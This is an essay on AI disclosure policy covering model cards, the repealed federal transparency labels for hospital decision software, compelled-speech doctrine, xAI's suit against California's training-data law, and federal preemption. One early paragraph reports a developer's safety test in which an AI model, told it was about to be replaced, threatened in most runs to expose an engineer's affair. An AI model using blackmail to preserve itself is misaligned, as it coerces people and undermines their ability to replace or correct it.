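Some of these ratings, particularly the one for restaurants, would need another look now. The idea of a routine still seems right, and it is useful for thinking about AI. A water company that buys software already has a list of questions for vendors and someone whose job is to read the answers. A person who asks a chatbot about a rash has no such process, and might ignore the same error rate that the company reviews carefully.

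### Who reads AI documentation

Researchers know much more about what AI documentation contains than about who reads it. One of the few experiments is by Weixin Liang and colleagues, who analyzed about 32,000 model cards on the Hugging Face site in a 2024 study. They wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and weekly downloads rose moderately afterwards. This suggests that people choosing models there pay some attention to the cards, although a fuller card may also make a model easier to find. Download counts also don't show whether anyone read the section on limitations.

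Journalists read some disclosures. The 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test with a fictional scenario in which the model, working as an office assistant, learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In most runs, the model threatened to expose the affair. News outlets around the world reported this within days, so the passage reached millions of people who will never open a system card. Reporters have also noticed missing disclosures. In spring 2025, they pointed out that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and the company published one some weeks later.

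This scrutiny is probably one reason developers take care over these documents. But reporters look for what is surprising, so they are more likely to cover a model that blackmails a fictional engineer than one that misreads 4 percent of water bills. For ordinary risks, news coverage is a poor substitute for buyers reading the disclosures themselves.

Hospitals are the best-studied buyers. In a 2025 article, Paige Nong and colleagues reported that 65 percent of the 2,425 hospitals in a national survey used predictive models, and that 79 percent of those got models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Of the hospitals using predictive models, 61 percent had checked accuracy on their own patients' data and 44 percent had checked for bias. The government's figures for 2024 were higher, at around four in five for accuracy and three in four for bias. Hospitals report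 on themselves in these surveys and may overstate how much they check. Still, most say they do the kind of checking for which a model card would be useful.

### The federal model-card rule for medical software

From January 2025, hospitals had a legal source of such information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies electronic health record systems. Certification is formally voluntary, but hospitals need certified systems for some Medicare programs. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), more than 96 percent of hospitals and 78 percent of office-based doctors use them. ONC had no general power over AI, but it could affect most hospitals and office-based doctors by changing the certification requirements.

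The rule it adopted in January 2024, known as HTI-1, covered "predictive decision support interventions," meaning software that learns from data and makes a prediction or recommendation about a patient. A common example is an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A certified system that offered such a tool had to show its users 31 facts, which the agency called source attributes. They covered who built and funded the tool, its purpose, the data behind it, its known risks, its performance and how its maker would maintain it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists others, including uses that were out of scope and whether the tool relied on demographic data. The descriptions had to be in plain language, on the screen or behind a link.

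Vendors also had to manage the risks of their tools. But after objections that its first draft was too broad, the agency limited the duties to tools that the vendor supplied as part of its certified product, as the law firm Hooper Lundy explains. A hospital got a label for a sepsis alert bought from its records company, but the rule did not entitle it to one for a rival alert from another firm, so it often could not compare the two.

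ONC had estimated that for sepsis alone, better-informed hospitals would choose more sensitive tools and save up to $3 billion over ten years.

#### The proposal to repeal it

On 29 December 2025, less than a year after the labels appeared, the agency proposed to abolish them along with the risk-management duty. Some of its reasons were political. The rule had cited two of President Biden's executive orders, which President Trump had revoked, and a new order required agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The proposal, in the Federal Register (2025), also cited reports from software vendors that most clinicians lacked the time or the technical background to use the information. ONC said that it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a single attribute, or that the labels had led a hospital to drop a bad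 algorithm or test one locally. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume that hospitals would find the information valuable.

This is much weaker than it sounds. The vendors' report was an April 2025 letter from the trade association of the companies that had to produce the labels, written about three months after the labels arrived. A lack of public evidence also means little if nobody tracked use of the labels. Elsewhere in the same proposal, ONC cites vendors' records to show that customers of Epic, a large records company, reconciled 66 million medications in 2024, but it cites no comparable count of how often anyone opened a label. A vendor whose system displays the label through a link could presumably log the clicks.

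The time allowed was also short. A hospital that rejected a tool in mid-2025 because of its label would have had little reason to publish this, and a researcher studying the labels' effect would probably not have finished collecting data by December.

The agency's argument about uneven treatment was stronger. Vendors of certified records had to label their tools while other technology companies selling similar ones did not, and ONC acknowledged that it lacked the authority to treat them alike. This puts certified vendors at a disadvantage and makes the labels less useful for comparison, but it is at least as much a reason for Congress to extend the duty as it is a reason to drop it.

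#### Objections from California and the industry

California's attorney general filed an objection on 27 February 2026. Since August 2022 his office had been asking hospitals how they check commercial decision tools for racial and ethnic bias. Many said they relied on the vendor's word that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and had little insight into how it was built because the important details were proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but could not point to any assessment of whether that reduced bias (California Department of Justice, 2026).

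Those answers suggest a need for labels, but they do not show that hospitals used the ones they got. The same is true of a survey the letter cites from the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, in which about 90 percent of some 150 respondents rated transparency as important. People who join such a coalition would be expected to say that. The letter gives better evidence when it reports that the coalition had put its own model cards to use in 36 health systems, since this is at least something that hospitals did.

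The letter mainly argued that if clinicians find the cards hard to use, the agency should revise them rather than abandon them. It also argued that an executive order cannot by itself justify repealing a regulation, because courts expect an agency to give its own reasons.

Nor was the industry unanimous. WEDI, an association that works on electronic health data, also opposed changing the decision-support requirements, according to TechTarget.

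#### The final rule

ONC released the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. The proposal would have cut 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria, but the final rule cuts 14, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes this as a significant scaling back. The rule still removes the labels entirely, along with the duty to manage the tools' risks.

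*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports the agency's estimate that the rule will save $1.55 billion. This is the present value of about $108 million a year in perpetuity. It covers every change in the rule, so it does not measure the cost of the labels alone. The EHR Association (2026), the trade group for the records companies, said it was pleased that the agency had adopted a number of its recommendations.

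Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of the comments on the labels opposed removing them. Some commenters told ONC that it was considering the wrong readers, because a nurse on a night shift would never study training data and the labels were needed by people who buy software, govern its use and investigate accidents. ONC acknowledged that transparency had value but maintained that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care and that the burden discouraged investment. It said that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

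The reply does not really answer the objection, because evidence that clinicians ignore a label at the bedside is not evidence about a purchasing committee that reads it once, months earlier. The two alternatives are also not full substitutes for the label. Many decision-support tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's review. The discrimination rule requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to find out whether their tools discriminate, which is harder without a label stating whether a tool uses race, sex or age.

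The rule appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October. Most of it takes effect on 28 December 2026, and a few provisions on 1 January 2027, according to GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The labels will have lasted just under two years. After that, a hospital can still get the 31 facts by writing them into its contract, as Nonalgorithmic advises, preferably with a fresh set at every update. A large hospital system can insist on that, but a rural hospital with one supplier and no AI committee probably can't.

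### Three gaps, tested on the health rule

In January 2026, ten Stanford researchers, including Daniel Ho, who worked on the restaurant re-analysis, offered a way to diagnose such failures. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines laws that require developers to describe their training data, such as California's AB 2013, and identifies three gaps between what these laws promise and what they deliver.

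A *specification gap* exists when the disclosures a law requires cannot achieve its purpose even if every company complies. Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a developer trained its model on her book. AB 2013 requires the developer to state whether its data included copyrighted material, and the answer will nearly always be yes. She needs what Shen and colleagues call membership access, the ability to submit her book and learn whether it was in the training data. Full access to the data would tell her more, but developers would strongly resist it.

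An *enforcement gap* exists when nobody can verify that disclosures are true. Outsiders have great trouble checking a description of training data by questioning the finished model, since a model can memorize a passage and never repeat it. They cannot learn from the model whether people consented to the use of their data or what the workers who labeled it were paid. Complaints from those people and workers may be the only way to discover a false statement.

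The *outcome gap* is the gap between accurate disclosure and any change in what developers do. In discussing it, Shen and colleagues draw on the literature on disclosure's failures, including Ben-Shahar and Schneider, and on the worry that publishing documents can let companies appear to reform without doing so.

The health rule had all three problems, in different degrees. Sepsis prediction is an example of the specification gap, and ONC had used it to estimate savings. Epic had reported that its sepsis model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. In a 2021 study that California's letter cites, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on about 27,700 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, and it scored 0.63. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis while sending alerts for 18 percent of all hospital stays. A label that accurately gave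 the vendor's figure would have misled Michigan's buyers. They needed a result from patients like theirs, or a test kit for getting one.

The rule also made the information available too late, inside software the hospital already ran. The best time to read it is before signing the contract. Fung, Graham and Weil would have predicted that this timing alone would cause problems.

A certifier can see at once whether a screen has a field for outside validation. Judging the quality of that validation takes data and statistical training, and most hospitals would have had to take the vendor's word for it, much as they told California they already did. Serious checking produces information that a vendor could not have put on a label before launch. Nonalgorithmic describes records from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62 percent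 of requests, and the figure rose to 84 percent after human review, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the software had not. The government had kept those figures, and the public has them because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the records.

ONC relied on the outcome gap, for which evidence is missing. Shen and colleagues argue that transparency often fails to change behavior and should be redesigned so that it does. ONC suspected the same failure but chose repeal, without measuring whether anyone used the labels. The framework Shen and colleagues propose can't settle whether that was a mistake, because the available data can't distinguish a label that no one used from one whose use no one recorded.

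Epic overhauled its sepsis model in 2022, after Wong's study and critical press coverage, and more than two years before any hospital saw a federal label. Outside experts did the work that lawmakers hope intermediaries will do under disclosure laws. They needed a hospital's patient records to do it, and the only thing they needed from the vendor was its accuracy figure, to show how far the model fell short of it.

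The repeal could supply some of the missing evidence. From 28 December, some hospitals will keep getting the 31 facts through their contracts and others will lose them. Over the next few years, researchers could compare how often each group rejects, adjusts or switches off a predictive tool, allowing for better-run hospitals being more likely to ask for the facts. They would learn more about the value of model cards than the government did in the two years it required them.

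## Constitutional and federal limits on required disclosure

The federal agency that required labels for medical software has decided to end them. Courts can also strike down a state's AI disclosure law for violating the First Amendment, and the federal government can override it. Since December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI has been asking courts to block one such law, and the Trump administration has been looking for ways to override many of them.

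### Why a required label is compelled speech

A law that requires a lender to print an APR makes it state something it might prefer to omit. The First Amendment protects the choice to stay silent as well as to speak, so courts treat such a law as compelled speech and ask whether the government has a good enough reason for it. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests.

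| Test | Speech it covers | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most speech whose content a law dictates | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law | The law fails |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, without going further than necessary | Uncertain |
| *Zauderer* review | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, and no undue burden | The law survives |

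Commercial speech is, roughly, advertising and other speech about a sale. The Supreme Court gave it firm protection in 1976, when it struck down Virginia's ban on advertising prescription drug prices, relying heavily on consumers' interest in the information. Laws that require sellers to disclose more facts serve the same interest, which is why courts have usually reviewed labeling requirements leniently.

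*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) was about an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. They could still owe court costs, which many readers would not have distinguished from fees. Ohio disciplined the lawyer for leaving that out, and the Supreme Court upheld that part of the discipline. It held that a seller has only a "minimal" constitutional interest in withholding a particular fact about its services.

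In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to extend this lenient treatment to a California law on crisis pregnancy centers, which try to persuade women not to have abortions. Licensed centers had to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The notice described the state's services instead of the centers' own, and the Court considered abortion a controversial subject. But the Court said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about products.

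Lower courts have since disagreed about how much *NIFLA* changed. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, upheld a local rule requiring retailers to warn customers that carrying a cell phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. Later decisions in the circuit blocked cancer warnings for glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical that forms in fried and roasted food, because scientific disagreement about the risk was enough to make the warnings "controversial."

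Two 2024 Ninth Circuit decisions are closer to AI. In a case brought by the social network X, the court blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they handle hate speech, misinformation and similar subjects. It suggested that the state could make a company publish its existing policies, but not make it take positions on categories chosen by the state. In the other case, the court blocked a law requiring online services to assess the risks their products posed to children. Those assessments would have gone to the attorney general on request, not to the public, so a court can block a reporting law even when the reports are confidential.

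### Facts and judgments in an AI report

The Ninth Circuit's decision in a climate case on 9 November 2026 is probably the best guide to how it would treat AI risk reports. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two climate disclosure laws in 2023, the first of their kind in any state. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change.

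A divided panel found that California could probably require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, because these are facts about the company that matter to investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court credited studies finding that such reporting cuts emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. But the court found that California probably could not require companies to report the emissions of their suppliers and customers. Companies would have to rely on other people's data or industry averages, and the court thought the link to investors' decisions too weak.

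The court also found the risk reports under SB 261 likely unconstitutional. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the reports required companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The ruling was preliminary, and the full court or the Supreme Court may review it.

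AI disclosures vary in much the same way:

| Disclosure | Mainly fact or judgment? | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages, kinds of output | Fact | Low |
| Notice that a chatbot is AI | Fact | Low |
| Score on a named test, with the format and number of runs | Fact, though the choice of test may be contested | Fairly low |
| Extent of outside testing | Fact | Fairly low |
| Sources of training data | Fact | Now before the Ninth Circuit |
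| Summary of a catastrophic-risk assessment | Judgment about future events | High |
| Official warning that a model is dangerous | Judgment, in the government's words | High if experts disagree |

The catastrophic-risk summaries that California's SB 53 requires from large developers look the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. A developer must use the state's definition of catastrophe to predict what strangers might do with its model, such as make nerve agents. The summaries are also more useful to the public than to buyers, which makes them harder to call commercial speech. California would have an easier time defending a mandatory label on billing errors, which it does not require.

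But SB 53 is easier to defend than the climate-risk law in some respects. The developer reports on a product it has built and is about to release, and on tests it has already run. It also sets its own danger thresholds and does not have to reveal how it thinks society should respond to AI. A court could reasonably treat much of the report as an account of the company's own work.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about a product instead of judgments, and not to make companies adopt the government's view of a disputed question. A law following this advice could require a developer to report, for example, that its model scored 61 percent on a test of virus knowledge, that experts averaged 45 percent, and that the company's own threshold was 50 percent. It would not require the developer to say whether the model was dangerous. Outsiders can also check these facts more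 easily than an opinion. However, officials would lose the developer's overall assessment, which depends on evidence that no single score contains.

The climate case also shows the risk of combining the two kinds of disclosure in one law. The Ninth Circuit told the trial court to decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the rule on suppliers' emissions. If it cannot, California could lose even the reports that the appeals court considered likely lawful. AI developers may worry more about the court's observation that California could have regulated emissions directly, because the equivalent for AI would be limits on the models themselves.

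### What xAI is challenging

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use must post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The law covers free products, has no minimum company size and reaches back to systems released since the start of 2022. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the 12 required topics:

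1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the data serves the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, as a range or estimate where necessary
4. the types of data points
5. whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. how and why the developer cleaned or modified the data
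10. when the data was collected
11. when the developer first used it
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated

According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), AB 2013 requires a new training-data summary after any update, including retraining or fine-tuning, that materially changes how the system works or performs. This trigger is clearer than the one in SB 53, which doesn't define "substantially modified version." AB 2013 exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defense systems available only to federal agencies. It sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law.

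xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and now goes by SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a summary that it said revealed no trade secrets. It feared that the state would demand more, and California would not promise to leave it alone. That was enough for the court to hear the case, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports.

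#### Property, speech and vagueness

xAI's property claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. A trade secret can count as property, and xAI argues that a list of its data sources would show rivals what to collect. The law applies back to 2022, which helps the claim because xAI built some models before it had notice that it would have to describe their data.

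Judge Jesus Bernal found the claim too abstract. xAI had acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping datasets and argued that the differences between them mattered, but it never alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. xAI also had to explain why its rivals could comply. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that the claim is weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing. OpenAI's summary groups its data into public data, partner data, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018.

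On its free speech claim, xAI argued that the law dictates content and must pass strict scrutiny. It also alleged that California wanted to expose data that the state considered biased. Bernal traced the language about bias to a labor federation that had supported the bill. The statute does not mention bias or tell developers to change their models. Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI products. Someone with a medical question, for example, might reasonably want to know whether a model had trained on medical data.

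He then chose intermediate scrutiny over *Zauderer*, the gentler of the two remaining tests. He was inclined to think the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he did not apply *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has mostly used it for misleading advertising. PPC Land wrongly calls *Zauderer* the stricter test. Under intermediate scrutiny, he thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he left open whether the law demanded more than necessary, and said that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning.

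xAI's vagueness claim concerned terms the law does not define, such as "dataset" and "data point," and the law's non-exhaustive list of topics. Bernal noted that xAI used "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. He did not decide what a company must disclose about a system it licenses from someone else, because xAI had not alleged that it licensed one.

On 4 March 2026 he refused to suspend the law while the case continues. To get a preliminary injunction, a company must show, among other things, that it is likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge had not upheld the law in denying the injunction. He could still strike it down after a trial.

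#### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and the district judge paused the case in the meantime. In July the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually brings cases against government restrictions on speech, filed a brief on California's side. It argued that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that help accurate information about commercial products reach the public, as long as they do not unduly burden the company's own speech (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) made a similar case with 28 scholars and groups.

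The appeals court heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is hard for California because its two main defenses are in tension. The state answers the property claim by arguing that a summary can be too general to reveal a secret, and the speech claim by arguing that the summary tells consumers something worth knowing. OpenAI's four broad groups would easily fit the first argument but would do little to help a buyer choose between two chatbots.

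The November climate ruling probably helps California because a developer's choice of training data, like a company's own emissions, is part of its own operations. The developer also holds the data, so it does not need to guess what a supplier did. xAI can reply that investors have used emissions figures for years, while nobody has shown that chatbot users choose by training data.

The court had not ruled as of 28 November, according to Popular AI, and developers must still publish the summaries. The appeal concerns only the temporary block, but the court's choice of test would affect many other cases. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad win for the company could threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, expects the judges to lean toward California.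 Ninth Circuit decisions also do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, so the threat to those states' laws would be indirect. But the Supreme Court could take up the question, and even intermediate scrutiny would give companies better grounds to sue than *Zauderer* does.

### How the 1965 cigarette law protected manufacturers

Congress can override a state's disclosure law without any dispute about free speech, because valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. The best-known example in labeling began in 1964, after the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. The FTC adopted a rule, which cigarette companies wanted to avoid, requiring packs and advertisements to disclose that smoking is dangerous and may cause death from cancer and other diseases.

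The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act replaced the FTC's rule the next year. The Act used much milder wording ("may be hazardous") and barred states, cities and federal agencies from requiring any other health statement. Cigarette makers had to print only one sentence nationwide, and their advertising carried no warnings for almost four years.

The protection later extended to lawsuits. Congress strengthened the warning in an act that took effect in 1970, but barred states from imposing their own health requirements on cigarette advertising. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that this provision blocked claims that a company should have put more warnings in its advertisements after 1969. Smokers could still sue over false statements. The act limited the duty to inform but left the ban on deception largely in place. The right Kennedy had described included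 both.

Other disclosure laws of the period left states different amounts of room:

| Federal law | What states may require |
|---|---|
| Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act, 1965 | No other health statement on the pack |
| Fair Packaging and Labeling Act, 1966 | No net-quantity labeling that is less strict or different |
| Truth in Lending Act, 1968 | Further disclosures, unless they are inconsistent with federal law |
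| Energy Policy and Conservation Act, 1975 | Only fuel economy disclosures identical to the federal ones |

There is a good case for one national format when buyers need to compare numbers. If each state prescribed its own test of billing errors, a company might publish several error rates for the same software, and customers would struggle to compare products, as borrowers did in the 1950s when lenders quoted rates in different ways. This supports barring states from requiring conflicting measures of the same thing, but not barring them from requiring disclosure on subjects the federal label doesn't cover, as the cigarette law did.

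### The push for a federal AI standard

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The standard would displace conflicting state laws. The FCC's chair, Brendan Carr, said the next day that the agency would open the proceeding, according to *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* (Roy, 2025).

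The order resembles the 1965 law in offering developers a single disclosure in place of many. But Congress wrote the cigarette law, and a president cannot override state laws by order alone. The FCC can override them only where Congress has given it the power, and its main responsibilities are telephone, broadband and broadcasting. In 1967 it required broadcasters that carried cigarette commercials to air the case against smoking as well, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule despite the 1965 act. The FCC does not, however, license AI developers as it does broadcasters.

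Attorneys general from 23 jurisdictions raised much the same objection, telling the FCC that state laws on matters such as AI rent-setting and consumer scams were not "remotely related" to limits on who may run a telecommunications network (Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*). Colorado's Philip Weiser, who led the effort, threatened to sue over the order. Industry groups supported the FCC's inquiry (Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*).

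The order gave the FTC the narrower task of explaining how federal law affects state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. In 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that a federal regulatory scheme preempts such a law to the extent that the two conflict. It took comments until 31 July. A requirement to publish test results does not change what a model tells its users, so the statement seems to pose little direct threat to SB 53.

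Congress has the clearest power to replace state laws, and members introduced several proposals in 2026:

- In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft in June that would preempt state AI laws for three years and write existing federal programs into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
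- A Senate draft reported in September would override state AI laws, but it would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).
- The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have the FTC set disclosure rules for the training data of high-impact models, as Sokhansanj and Arnold describe.

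The Senate draft would replace state disclosure laws with something closer to Kennedy's remedy for drugs, because the government could block a model instead of relying on buyers to read about its risks. This might not help the water company, since an agency looking for catastrophic dangers would have no reason to stop a model that misstates bills. The House draft's three-year limit resembles the cigarette law's temporary ban on requiring warnings in advertisements. That ban's expiry in 1969 gave Congress a reason to act, because the FTC was ready to require the warnings once it could.

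The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, written after Democratic gains in the November midterm elections, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought a federal standard was possible.

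SB 53 allows federal rules to stand in for its own on one subject, the reporting of critical safety incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow those rules instead, and it violates SB 53 if it breaks them. This lets a company avoid filing twice without lowering the standard, and California can withdraw the designation if the federal rules weaken. The clause covers only incident reports, so a federal label would not replace the state's transparency reports unless Congress or California changed the law.

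A federal labeling requirement would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits Congress and federal agencies as much as the states. If the courts accept xAI's argument for strict scrutiny, a national standard for describing training data would be as hard to defend as California's.
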